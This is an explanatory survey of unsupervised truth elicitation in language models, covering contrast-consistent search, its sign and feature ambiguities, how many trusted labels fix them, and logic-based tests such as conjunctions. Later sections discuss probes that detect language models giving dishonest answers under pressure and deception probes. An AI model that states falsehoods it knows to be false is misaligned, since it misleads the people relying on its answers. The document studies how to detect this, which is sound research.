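# Minimal anchors for unsupervised truth elicitation in language models

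## What consistency alone leaves undetermined

Unsupervised truth elicitation is the attempt to find out from a language model which statements are true, without supplying any correct answers. People usually ask a model a question and read its reply, but the reply can be false even when the model contains the information needed to answer correctly. A model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may make errors the raters don't catch. Both problems get worse on questions that people can't answer, for which there are also no correct answers to train on.

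Unsupervised methods try to avoid this problem by looking inside the network, where true and false statements may leave different traces. Truth has logical constraints, such as that a statement and its denial cannot both be true, so one can search the network's internal state for a property that satisfies them. But many properties other than truth satisfy them too, so extra information is needed to determine which property the search has found. How little information is enough remains an open question.

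### How contrast-consistent search works

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced the best-known of these methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It starts with yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" A researcher writes each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" ($x^+$) and once with the answer "No" ($x^-$). One text in this contrast pair is true and the other false, and the researcher doesn't need to know which.

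The model reads each text, and the researcher records its activations, the numbers the network computes internally along the way. Usually these come from a single layer, at the last word of the text. Each text yields a long list of numbers, $\phi(x)$. A probe is a small classifier that takes this list as input. The probe in CCS multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

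$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \phi(x) + b)$$

The score is meant to be the probability that the text is true. Finding good weights $\theta$ and a good offset $b$ would be routine with the correct answers, but CCS finds them without using any.

The two texts in a pair differ in truth, but they also differ in their last word, which is much easier to detect. Before training, CCS therefore subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. The two groups then have the same average, and each text's remaining activations show how it differs from a typical text in its group.

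Training then minimizes a loss with two terms. The consistency term penalizes a pair whose scores do not add up to one:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2$$

A probe that scores every text 0.5 satisfies this perfectly and is useless. The confidence term discourages that by asking for at least one low score in each pair:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

Suppose the probe gives the cat question 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No". The consistency term is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$ and the confidence term is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, so the pair's loss is 0.05. CCS adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

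After training there are two estimates that the answer is "Yes", namely $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. They may differ slightly, so the method averages them:

$$\tilde{p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(x^+) + (1 - p(x^-))\right]$$

For the cat question this gives 0.85, and anything above 0.5 counts as a "Yes".

In 2022, Burns and colleagues tested CCS, which infers answers from a model's activations, on six models and ten datasets, from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a calibration step that forced their answers to split evenly between the two options. A probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%, which served as a ceiling. (These averages leave out one model, T0, because its training had covered nine of the ten datasets.) In another test, putting absurd questions and answers at the start of the prompt cut UnifiedQA's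 direct accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. It isn't clear that the absurd answers misled the model, since correct answers in the same place had a similar effect, but CCS was still more accurate than the model's output.

### Which group is the true one

Replacing each score $p$ from any trained probe with $1 - p$ swaps its "Yes" and "No" predictions, so a probe that was 90% accurate becomes 10% accurate. A linear probe can always make this change by reversing the signs of $\theta$ and $b$.

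Replacing the probe with its mirror image doesn't change the consistency term. If the two scores of a pair sum to one, the replacement only swaps them, so the confidence term doesn't change either. The original loss is then exactly the same for both probes. Because of this sign ambiguity, the probe separates two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is true.

When the scores do not sum to one, the original confidence term breaks the tie slightly. The pair scored 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8, and its loss drops from 0.05 to 0.02. This might look like a clue to the right sign, but it is only a side effect of a term that rewards scores near 0 and ignores scores near 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, point out that a probe forced to give one constant score does best at 0.4, for no good reason. (LLM stands for large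 language model.) They use a symmetrized version instead:

$$L_{\text{conf}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-),\, 1 - p(x^+),\, 1 - p(x^-)\}^2$$

With this correction both versions of the example pair have a loss of 0.02, and the symmetry is exact for every probe.

Burns and colleagues knew about the problem. In their evaluation, they computed the accuracy of both possible labellings on the test set and reported the better one. This is reasonable for testing whether the two groups line up with truth at all, but it takes one bit of information from the correct answers. A probe that got 30% of the questions right would have counted as 70% accurate, and no probe could score below 50%, so even untrained random probes gain from the rule. The paper's appendix sketches a way to tell which labelling is correct without the answers, using statements joined by "and", but the reported accuracies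 don't use it.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) still choose the sign of their fully unsupervised probes by taking whichever direction gives the higher AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a random true item scores above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is backwards. Computing it requires correct answers, which a user of these methods would lack.

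### Whether the groups track truth at all

The sign ambiguity is a smaller problem than the feature ambiguity, which is that a probe may separate statements by some property other than truth that satisfies the same loss. Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems about the feature ambiguity.

The proof of the first theorem works for any yes-or-no property $h$ of the questions, such as whether a question contains a digit. Consider a probe that scores the "Yes" text $h$ and the "No" text $1 - h$. The two scores always sum to one, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is also zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its averaged prediction is $h$.

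The second theorem covers probes with scores between 0 and 1 and uses the symmetrized loss. For any probe and any target labelling of the questions, there is another probe that has the same loss and produces the target labelling. It keeps the original probe's two scores for each question where the original answer agrees with the target, and replaces both with one minus themselves where it disagrees. Each replacement reverses that question's answer but leaves the pair's loss unchanged. The sign ambiguity comes from applying this flip to all the questions together, and the feature ambiguity from applying it to any subset of them.

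Four questions are enough to show the difference in size.

| Question | Truth | Truth reversed | Contains a digit | A coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Is 7 + 5 = 13? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is Lima in Peru? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Is iron a gas? | No | Yes | No | No |

Each of the four labellings in the table can reach zero loss, and so can the other twelve. There are sixteen in all:

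YYYY, YYYN, YYNY, YYNN, YNYY, YNYN, YNNY, YNNN,
NYYY, NYYN, NYNY, NYNN, NNYY, NNYN, NNNY, NNNN.

The correct labelling is YNYN. Suppose a reliable person says that the true group is the one containing the cat question. That rules out the second row and leaves the eight labellings that begin with Y, seven of which contain at least one error. Picking one labelling out of sixteen takes four bits, and naming the true group supplies one. With a thousand questions, it would still supply only one of the thousand bits needed.

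Real probes are more limited than this count suggests. Mean subtraction rules out YYYY and NNNN for a linear probe, because it makes the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations average to zero across the training questions. A linear probe can still fit the other fourteen patterns with loss arbitrarily close to zero, unless the activations line up in some special way. Linearity rules out more patterns only when there are many questions relative to the number of values in each activation list, and Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, note that probe training sets can easily be too small for this.

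Something is identifiable if the assumptions and enough data of the available kind leave only one answer. The theorems show that the CCS loss alone does not make truth identifiable, but they don't show that CCS fails in practice. Farquhar and colleagues say that their theorems establish only that such probes exist, and that training need not find them and a linear probe may not be able to express them. Which probe training produces depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure. CCS did beat direct questioning in 2022, so something besides the loss favoured truth on those datasets. The next question is whether it does so reliably.

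### What training finds in practice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distracting text to prompts. Their main experiments used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and film reviews from the IMDb dataset, with the task of classifying each review as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of the prompts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest, using the same word for both texts in a contrast pair. They then trained CCS probes from 50 random starting points, along with two simpler methods: k-means, which sorts the data into two clusters, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most.

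All three methods separated positive from negative reviews well without the extra words, but adding the words reduced accuracy on the reviews to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by "Banana" and "Shed" instead. The results of CCS depended on its starting point, and a substantial number of its probes predicted the added word with 100% accuracy. A probe trained on correct answers still worked, so the information about the reviews was still present. However, PCA and k-means mostly kept finding the right answer on a topic-classification dataset, and the added words had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, a model with additional training to follow instructions.

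A linear probe that simply detected the word "Banana" would break the consistency rule, because the word appears in both texts of a pair and both would get the same score. To satisfy the rule, the probe has to give high scores to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed", and low scores to the other two combinations. This is an exclusive-or (XOR) of two features, and a linear probe can read it only if the network's activations already contain a direction for the combination. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, which Marks posted in January 2024, reports experiments suggesting that activations often do, even for combinations with no obvious use. One commenter there points out that truth in a contrast pair is also an XOR, because the text is true when the word at the end matches the right answer. Truth and the planted word therefore both reach the probe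 as XORs, and mean subtraction removes neither.

Farquhar and colleagues concede that real data do not end in "Banana", and their next experiment was more realistic. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and after each review it gave her opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random. All three unsupervised methods now predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly on the review itself. T5-FLAN-XXL showed a similar pattern only after Alice had repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the probes may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt, which would explain the results as well as a representation of Alice's beliefs would.

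In a third experiment, Alice never stated an opinion on the text in question. Worked examples in the prompt showed her correctly identifying a text's topic except when it was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then matched Alice's answers, including the wrong ones about companies. PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate. The researchers had set each probe's sign using the correct answers on the non-company texts, so these CCS probes were wrong about companies despite having the right sign.

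Training probably lands on a planted word or a stranger's opinion because unsupervised methods tend to find whatever property stands out most strongly in the activations. Results in the 2022 paper hinted at this, since taking the direction of greatest variation in the differences between paired activations reached 70.1%, close to the 71.2% of CCS. Schouten and Bloem tested the two loss terms separately, using a Llama 2 model and five datasets on which full CCS scored 87% to 100%. Probes averaged 81% to 100% with only the confidence term and 60% to 70% with only the consistency term. The consistency term, which expresses the logical rule, therefore contributes less than the confidence term, which was supposed to be a safeguard. Schouten and Bloem explain this by noting that scores near 0 or 1 require large values along the probe's direction, so the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions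 in which the activations vary a lot. This means that CCS works when truth happens to be among the strongest differences within the pairs. Negation still matters, because the contrast pairs already build it into the data.

The most consistent direction in a model's activations sometimes doesn't track truth, even when nobody has planted a competing feature. Schouten and Bloem ranked directions by how consistently they differed within contrast pairs. One of their datasets was COPA, which asks which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third. Judging from the examples that scored highest and lowest on it, the top direction for COPA appeared to track whether an event was pleasant or unpleasant, and it predicted the right answer about as well as guessing. The second direction was right 70% of the time.

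Canavan and colleagues found the same thing on more recent models and with a wider range of methods. On school mathematics problems, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Most lost less than five points with extra punctuation and less than two with a change of tense. On political statements, nearly every method produced labels that matched the claim's political leaning better than its accuracy, even though the question in the prompt was whether the claim was factually correct. They attribute these results to salience, but they infer salience from the same results, so the explanation cannot yet predict which datasets are safe.

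A stricter notion of consistency might help. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others, subject to simple logical rules, such as that two different answers to a problem cannot both be true. Models trained on these labels matched models trained on correct answers on two benchmarks, one of mathematical solutions and one of common misconceptions. CCS never did nearly as well. But the method still depends on the wanted concept being prominent. In a deliberately impossible test, the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the model was told only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because agreement among labels could not reveal that preference.

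### Anchors

Choosing among the solutions that the consistency objective allows requires an anchor, which is any information from outside the objective that rules some of them out. How much information is needed depends on how many serious candidates there are. If networks contain only a handful of features that behave like truth, a few well-chosen facts could pick out the right one. Eight candidates, for example, would take three bits, as long as the facts distinguish them. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the number is small. They argue that representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and that each of those sets of beliefs could be as consistent as the truth.

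Researchers have tried anchors that address different ambiguities. Trusted labels are correct answers to a few of the questions. If the two groups already track truth, a handful of labels can show which one is true. Labels can also expose a wrong feature, but only if they include questions on which that feature and truth disagree. For example, labels on texts about films and animals would not have exposed the probes that gave wrong answers about companies.

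Logic and wording mainly help determine the sign. "And" is not symmetric between true and false, since a conjunction is true only when both of its statements are true, and the model has already learned what the words "true" and "false" mean in a prompt. Independent views, such as several phrasings of a question or several models, help resolve the feature ambiguity, because a property that depends on one phrasing should disappear when the phrasing changes. They do little to determine the sign, because views that agree perfectly still do so when all of them are reversed.

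In an intervention, researchers change the model's activations along a candidate direction and check whether its answers change too. This is meant to address the feature ambiguity by separating properties the model uses from properties a probe can merely read. It can also help determine the sign if the answers shift predictably towards "Yes" or "No". Labelled easy questions are meant to address both ambiguities on hard questions that have no labels. They fix the sign and rule out any feature that fails on the easy set, but the approach still depends on the assumption that the feature that fits the easy questions also follows the truth on the hard ones.

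## How many trusted labels are enough

The number of trusted labels a researcher needs depends on which ambiguity the labels must resolve. If a probe already separates true statements from false ones reasonably well, a couple of dozen random labels will usually show which group is the true one. Ruling out a wrong feature may take anywhere from one label to thousands, depending mostly on how often that feature differs from truth.

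### Fixing the sign

Statisticians studied the sign problem decades before anyone trained a CCS probe, as part of semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. Castelli and Cover (1995), in *On the exponential value of labeled samples*, analysed a very favourable case in which unlabelled data have already revealed exactly how the items in each of two classes are distributed, but not which class is which. Without labels, one can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right. With labels, one can calculate how probable they would be under each of the two namings and choose the more probable one. The classifier's error then falls exponentially with the number of labels, towards the lowest error that any classifier could achieve, which is above zero if the classes overlap. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of such results,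 calls the setting quite restrictive.

The same distinction between finding groups and naming them appears in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Informative Missing Labels in Weibull Mixture Models* (Wu, Wang and McLachlan, 2026). The paper studies data from two Weibull distributions, which engineers use to model how long parts last. Unlabelled data can identify both distributions but not which class each one represents. A partly labelled sample can determine this, provided both classes can appear among the labels.

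Dan, Leqi and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning*, extended the analysis to any number of classes, $K$. They compare the task to collecting coupons. If there are ten equally common, perfectly separate groups, each label names the group its item belongs to, but repeats add nothing, so the last few groups take the longest to find. Seeing all ten takes 29 random labels on average, or 19 if the last group is named by elimination. The number grows roughly as $K \log K$, and they prove that this many labels still suffice when the groups overlap and only approximate the true classes, as long as each group clearly fits its own class best. Truth elicitation usually has two classes, and with perfect groups a single label is enough to name both.

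Real probes make mistakes, so a single label can mislead. Suppose a probe's groups match truth on 70% of questions when the sign is right. A researcher labels an odd number of random questions, $n$, and keeps whichever sign agrees with most of the labels. The researcher picks the wrong sign when more than half of the labels fall on questions that the probe gets wrong:

$$P(\text{wrong sign}) = \sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, 0.3^{\,j}\, 0.7^{\,n-j}$$

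This is 30% for one label, about 8% for 11 and under 2% for 25. The table gives the same calculation for a worse probe and a better one.

| Accuracy with the right sign | 1 label | 5 labels | 11 labels | 25 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 32% | 25% | 15% |
| 70% | 30% | 16% | 8% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The probe's accuracy falls from 70% to 30% if its sign is wrong. Its expected accuracy is therefore 58% when one label is used to choose the sign, 67% with 11 labels and 69% with 25. Further labels for the sign could add less than one percentage point.

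Probes that are barely better than chance need many more labels. Dan and colleagues tested this with two bell curves whose centres lie a distance $\mu$ either side of zero. As the curves moved together, the number of labels needed grew as $1/\mu^2$, so halving the separation quadrupled the number. Majority voting needed about four times as many labels as the likelihood method, which gives more weight to items that lie well inside a group. A researcher could similarly give a label more weight when the probe is confident about that question, but this only helps if the probe is more accurate when it is more confident.

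General guarantees ask for far more labels than the direct calculation. For majority voting among $K$ equally common groups, Dan and colleagues prove that the naming is right with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$n \ge K \log(K/\delta)\left[1 + \frac{18}{\Delta^2}\right].$$

Here $\Delta$ is the correct class's share of a group minus the share of the next most common class. For the 70% probe, $K = 2$ and $\Delta = 0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. With a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 838 labels, while the direct calculation gives about 15. The formula is loose because it covers any number of groups and many kinds of data, takes a separate vote in each group, and adds up the chances of all the ways the votes could go wrong. It shows how the required number of labels grows, but it is a poor guide to how many to collect.

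These labels don't improve the groups themselves. Dan and colleagues bound the final error by the lowest possible error plus two terms. One shrinks as unlabelled data accumulate. The other measures the distance between the learned groups and the true classes, and it doesn't shrink with more labelled or unlabelled data. If a probe sorted film reviews by "Banana" and "Shed", the labels would divide about evenly within each group, and the vote on the sign would remain close to chance.

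Ben-David, Lu and Pál concluded more generally in 2008 that, roughly speaking, unlabelled data cannot reduce the number of labels needed for a guarantee without very strong assumptions about how the labels are distributed. The small numbers above depend on the assumption that the groups closely match the true and false statements, and the feature ambiguity is a reason to doubt it.

### Ruling out wrong features

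Suppose instead that a search has produced $k$ candidate features. One of them is truth, and nobody knows which. A researcher labels $m$ random questions and discards every candidate that gets one wrong. If a wrong candidate disagrees with truth on a fraction $d$ of all questions, it survives one label with probability $1-d$ and all of them with probability $(1-d)^m$. There are $k-1$ wrong candidates, so the chance that at least one survives is at most $(k-1)(1-d)^m$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

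$$m \ge \frac{\ln\big((k-1)/\delta\big)}{-\ln(1-d)}.$$

With 128 candidates and a 5% chance of failure, the number of labels is as follows.

| Share of questions on which wrong candidates disagree with truth | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 |
| 20% | 36 |
| 5% | 153 |
| 1% | 781 |
| 0% | no number is enough |

The number of candidates matters much less than the rate of disagreement. With a million candidates instead of 128, the number of labels needed in the first row rises only from 12 to 25, because each label removes about half of the remaining wrong candidates. In the last row, truth and another property agree on every question available for labelling, so labels from those questions cannot separate them.

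It isn't clear how many candidates a real network contains. With UnifiedQA, one can train a CCS probe, remove its direction from the activations, and train another. After 20 rounds, the probes are still almost as accurate as the first one. They could be using 20 different features, or they could be separating the same two groups in 20 ways, in which case they give nearly the same answers and there is little need to choose between them. The formula should therefore count different sets of answers, and there may be far fewer of those than directions.

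Discarding a candidate after one error is also too strict. If 1% of the trusted labels are wrong, the true feature survives 153 of them only about 21% of the time. And a probe that reads truth from activations will make some errors of its own, even when every label is right. It is safer to keep the candidate with the highest accuracy, but telling two imperfect candidates apart takes more labels. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give a bound for this case. To pick the best of $N$ candidates with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

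$$m = \frac{2\,(\ln 2N + \ln(1/\delta))}{\Delta^2}$$

random labels, where $\Delta$ is now the difference in error rate between the best candidate and the second best. The sign problem is a special case with two candidates, a probe and its mirror image. For the 70% probe, the bound asks for 55 labels, still more than the 15 from the direct calculation but far fewer than 838.

With 128 candidates, a best accuracy of 90% and a runner-up at 85%, the same bound gives 6,833 labels, compared with 153 in the error-free case. One mistake no longer eliminates a candidate, so there must be enough labels to detect a small difference in accuracy. The number actually needed is probably well below 6,833, because the bound doesn't account for how often the two candidates agree, but it still grows much faster than in the error-free case as the gap narrows.

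### Choosing which questions to label

Labeling a randomly chosen question doesn't narrow down the candidates if they all agree on the answer. If two candidates remain and they disagree on 5% of questions, it takes 59 random labels to have a 95% chance of hitting a question on which they differ. But the researcher already knows how both candidates answer, and so can find one of those questions and label only that one. With 128 candidates, seven labels would be enough if each question split the remaining candidates in half and every label was reliable.

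Lee and colleagues built a method called DivDis around this idea. It was developed for ordinary classifiers rather than truth probes, but the problem has the same form. In their example, every cow in the labelled photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier can fit the labels perfectly using either the animal or the background. DivDis also requires some unlabelled photographs that break this pattern, such as cows in the desert.

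The method trains one network with several output heads, each of which is a separate classifier. All the heads have to predict the labelled photographs correctly. On the unlabelled photographs, training minimizes the mutual information between each pair of heads:

$$L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i, \hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\otimes p(\hat y_j)\big)$$

The formula compares how often each combination of predictions occurs with how often it would occur if the heads were unrelated. It is zero when one head's prediction does not help predict the other's. Mutual information is as high when one head reverses all of another's answers as when it copies them, so minimizing it pushes the heads towards different features. Rewarding the heads for disagreeing would not do this, because one head could use the same feature as another and reverse every answer on the unlabelled photographs,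 which would reproduce the sign ambiguity. An optional third term discourages a head from giving every photograph the same label.

After training, DivDis ranks the unlabelled photographs by the total difference between the heads' predictions, $\sum_{i \neq j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|$. A person labels the top few, and the method keeps the head that gets the most of them right. If one head classifies by animal and the other by background, one labelled photograph of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between them.

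Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. They altered the labelled images so that every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, then measured accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background. Ordinary training scored 7.0%, worse than guessing, because the model had learned to classify by background. DivDis scored 82.4% with two heads and 16 labels to choose between them. Picking the better of two independently trained networks gave 36.0%, so the labels helped little unless training had produced a good option to choose. With four labels, DivDis outperformed two methods that retrained a classifier on 128 labels. On another task, which paired handwritten digits with photographs of vehicles, labelling one chosen example was enough to identify the better head.

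However, DivDis can only choose among the heads it has trained. In a harder test, each image was a collage of four pictures, and all four predicted the label equally well during training. With four heads, the best one for the most difficult picture was 53.4% accurate, barely above chance, while a reference classifier for the same picture reached 68.7%. More labels would not have helped, because no head had learned to classify that picture well.

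A truth probe could have the same problem if truth is one of the weaker features in the activations. If we choose questions to label because the candidates disagree on them, the sample isn't random, so the bound for random labels doesn't apply, and the winning candidate's accuracy on those questions is a poor estimate of its accuracy elsewhere.

### Comparing with random probes

Using labels to choose a probe's sign can make the probe look better than it is. Untrained probes with random weights average 75% accuracy on some easy datasets when each probe's sign is chosen using the correct answers. CCS reaches around 95% on those datasets, which is a much smaller lead over random probes than over the 50% expected from guessing.

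Without the choice of sign, random probes would average 50%, because each probe is as likely to be drawn as the same probe with its answers reversed. Choosing the sign can raise the average to 75% only if many directions in the activations contain some information about truth. That is plausible when true and false texts differ greatly, since a random direction will then usually pick up part of the difference. Writing the questions as contrast pairs and subtracting the averages also removes much of the variation that would otherwise hide this difference. A method's 75% accuracy on such a dataset may therefore come entirely from the data and the one bit that sets the sign.

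A fair baseline therefore uses random probes on the same activations, with the same mean subtraction and the same labels to set the sign. It should average over many random probes, since a single one can score well by chance. Canavan and colleagues include a baseline of this kind, with weight directions drawn uniformly at random. They also include one for prompting, in which the model sees worked examples with randomly assigned answers. If these examples help as much as ones with correct answers, the model has gained from seeing the format of the task rather than from the labels.

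Measuring a probe's accuracy on the same labels that set its sign inflates the result. If a probe has nothing to do with truth and a researcher uses 25 labels to pick the better sign, the probe will appear to be 58% accurate on average on those 25 questions. Using separate labels for the two steps removes this bias, but measuring accuracy takes more labels than setting the sign. Twenty-five random labels give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and reducing that to seven takes about 200 labels.

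The other obvious comparison is a probe trained directly on the trusted labels. If 25 labels are enough to train a good probe, there may be little reason to run an unsupervised search and use the labels only to interpret the result.

### Training probes on few labels

The smallest training set in use is a single contrast pair. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates eight earlier probes, including one trained this way. MacDiarmid and colleagues made it in 2024 by asking a model "Are you a helpful AI?" and subtracting the activations for "yes" from those for "no". The subtraction sets both the direction and the sign of the probe. But the two answers differ in many ways besides truth, including the word itself, so the probe depends on the difference in truth being the largest.

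Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, measured how probe performance changes with the number of examples. One task was to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B on the MASK benchmark, which asks a question neutrally to find out what the model believes, then asks again under pressure to say something false. Another was to detect spam emails using the activations of a smaller model.

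One study looked at cases where examples of dishonesty are rare but honest answers are plentiful. With between one and ten dishonest examples, training on all 340 honest ones gave better results than training on equal numbers of each. The average gain in AUROC for the five best probes was 0.055, but it fell to 0.007 with 50 to 150 dishonest examples. For spam, the corresponding gains were 0.045 and zero. In a separate test on Qwen3 models of different sizes, probes on larger models tended to need fewer examples of spam, though not at every step up in size.

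Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked a language model to write more spam emails based on the few real examples. Doubling the number of examples in this way raised AUROC by 0.026 for the best probes, about as much as collecting twice as many real ones. Making ten or twenty times as many reduced performance, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the generated emails.

The "handful" in the paper's title counts only the positive examples. The best results also relied on hundreds of labelled negatives, and the researchers used correct answers to remove items that the model had got wrong when asked neutrally. These choices are reasonable for detecting dishonesty, where the aim is to find out whether a model gives a false answer despite being able to give the correct one. But for someone seeking answers to questions that nobody can check, both count as extra labels. When spam probes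 trained on emails were tested on text messages, the additional negatives no longer clearly helped, and with 50 to 150 positives they reduced AUROC by 0.011.

Other probes keep improving with far more data. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained deception probes for three large models on examples from 28 families of situations, half of them honest and half deceptive. Increasing the training set from 39,000 examples to about 153,000 raised AUROC in all 12 combinations of probe and model, and the gain was statistically clear in nine. AUROC showed no clear sign of levelling off.

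The two results are compatible. Tyagi and Heimersheim mostly tested each probe on data from the same source as its training examples, where a few examples can be enough to find the relevant difference. A probe that has to recognise deception in many kinds of situation needs, for each misleading feature of those situations, examples where either the feature or deception is present but not both. In the earlier calculation, this means there are more wrong candidates, some of which rarely disagree with the right one.

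### Training a model on few labels and many questions

Researchers have also used small sets of labels to train the language model itself, rather than a probe. *TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. If a mathematics problem comes with a labelled answer, the reward can go to solutions that reach it. For unlabelled problems, the reward can go to whichever answer the model gives most often. But if that answer is wrong, training makes it even more common, and the model's performance can collapse later in training.

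Yang and colleagues therefore added a small number of problems with correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabelled (best unsupervised method) | 38.3% |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, simply combined | 40.0% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, with TraPO | 42.6% |

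Training with 1,000 labels gave better results than training on 45,000 unlabelled problems. Simply adding unlabelled problems to the labelled ones gained only 0.6 points, so including labels in training isn't enough. TraPO uses the labels to decide which unlabelled problems to trust.

The method tracks how often the model gets each labelled problem right during training. For each unlabelled problem, it tracks how often the model's solutions agree with the most common answer. It then computes the cosine similarity between each unlabelled problem's curve and the average curve for trusted problems, and trains on the problems with the most similar curves.

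Suppose the trusted problems go from 20% to 50% to 80%. An unlabelled problem that goes from 30% to 50% to 70% has a similarity of 0.99. One that stays at 90% has a similarity of 0.90, so it ranks lower even though the model is more consistent about it. Ranking by similarity can therefore filter out some errors that the model was confident about from the start. It cannot rule out a wrong answer that gradually becomes popular, because that problem's curve would look just like that of a problem the model was learning to solve.

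Training with TraPO on 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems gave better results on every benchmark than training on all 45,000 problems with their correct answers. Label efficiency alone cannot explain this, because the fully labelled run had many more correct answers. Part of the benefit probably comes from selecting problems that are useful to train on.

Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026) used even fewer labels in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*. They had a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, attempt 200 mathematics problems with known answers, and trained a second copy to judge whether a solution was correct. The first copy then attempted 100,000 problems without known answers. Kato and colleagues kept the 2,911 solutions that the judge was most confident were right and trained the model on those and the original 200.

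Training on 200 labelled problems and a large supply of unlabelled questions raised the model's accuracy from 25.2% to 30.1%. This was almost as high as the 30.6% it reached when trained on 3,000 labelled problems. Training on the 200 labelled problems alone gave 26.6%.

However, Kato and colleagues also used 500 problems with known answers to decide when to stop training both the judge and the final model, which brings the total to 700 labels. The run with only 200 training labels may have benefited from the extra 500 as well. The test set also had 500 problems, so each accuracy has a margin of error of about four points, and the 3.5-point advantage over 200 labels alone could be partly luck.

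## Fixing the sign without labelled answers: logic, base rates and wording

When nobody can check the answers, researchers may not have even a couple of dozen they trust. They can still work out which group of statements is true, without knowing the correct answer to any question in the task, by using any one of three facts. True and false statements behave differently when joined by "and" or "or", one kind is often more common than the other, and the model has already learned from its training text how people use the words "true" and "false".

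### The conjunction test

In an appendix to their paper, Burns and colleagues describe how to tell which group contains the true statements by combining statements. Suppose a probe puts "Cats are mammals" in group A and "Iron is a gas" in group B. If the groups track truth, exactly one of the statements is true, so the claim that both are true must be false and the claim that at least one is true must be true. The researcher can work this out without knowing anything about cats or iron. If the probe puts the "both" claim in group B, then B is the false group.

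Joining two statements from the same group with "and" or "or" doesn't help identify the true group. The joined statement has the same truth value as its parts, so it belongs in their group whichever group is true.

The rule for negation, which CCS already uses, can't determine the sign. Let $v(A)$ be 1 if $A$ is true and 0 if it is false, and let $v'(A) = 1 - v(A)$ be the same labelling with true and false reversed. The rule for negation has the same form in both:

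$$v(\text{not } A) = 1 - v(A) \quad\Rightarrow\quad v'(\text{not } A) = 1 - v'(A)$$

The rule for "and" does not:

$$v(A \text{ and } B) = \min\{v(A), v(B)\} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v'(A \text{ and } B) = \max\{v'(A), v'(B)\}$$

Taking the maximum is the rule for "or". Reversing true and false turns every "and" into an "or" and every "or" into an "and", but leaves "not" unchanged, which logicians call duality. If we found an unknown connective in a foreign language and saw only how it sorts statements into two groups, it could mean "and", with group A as the true group, or "or", with group A as the false one. The conjunction test works because knowing which English word means "and" supplies the missing bit.

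Other logical rules have the same weakness as negation. The rule linking "At least two of these three statements are true" to the three statements stays the same when true and false are swapped throughout, so no number of such statements would determine the sign.

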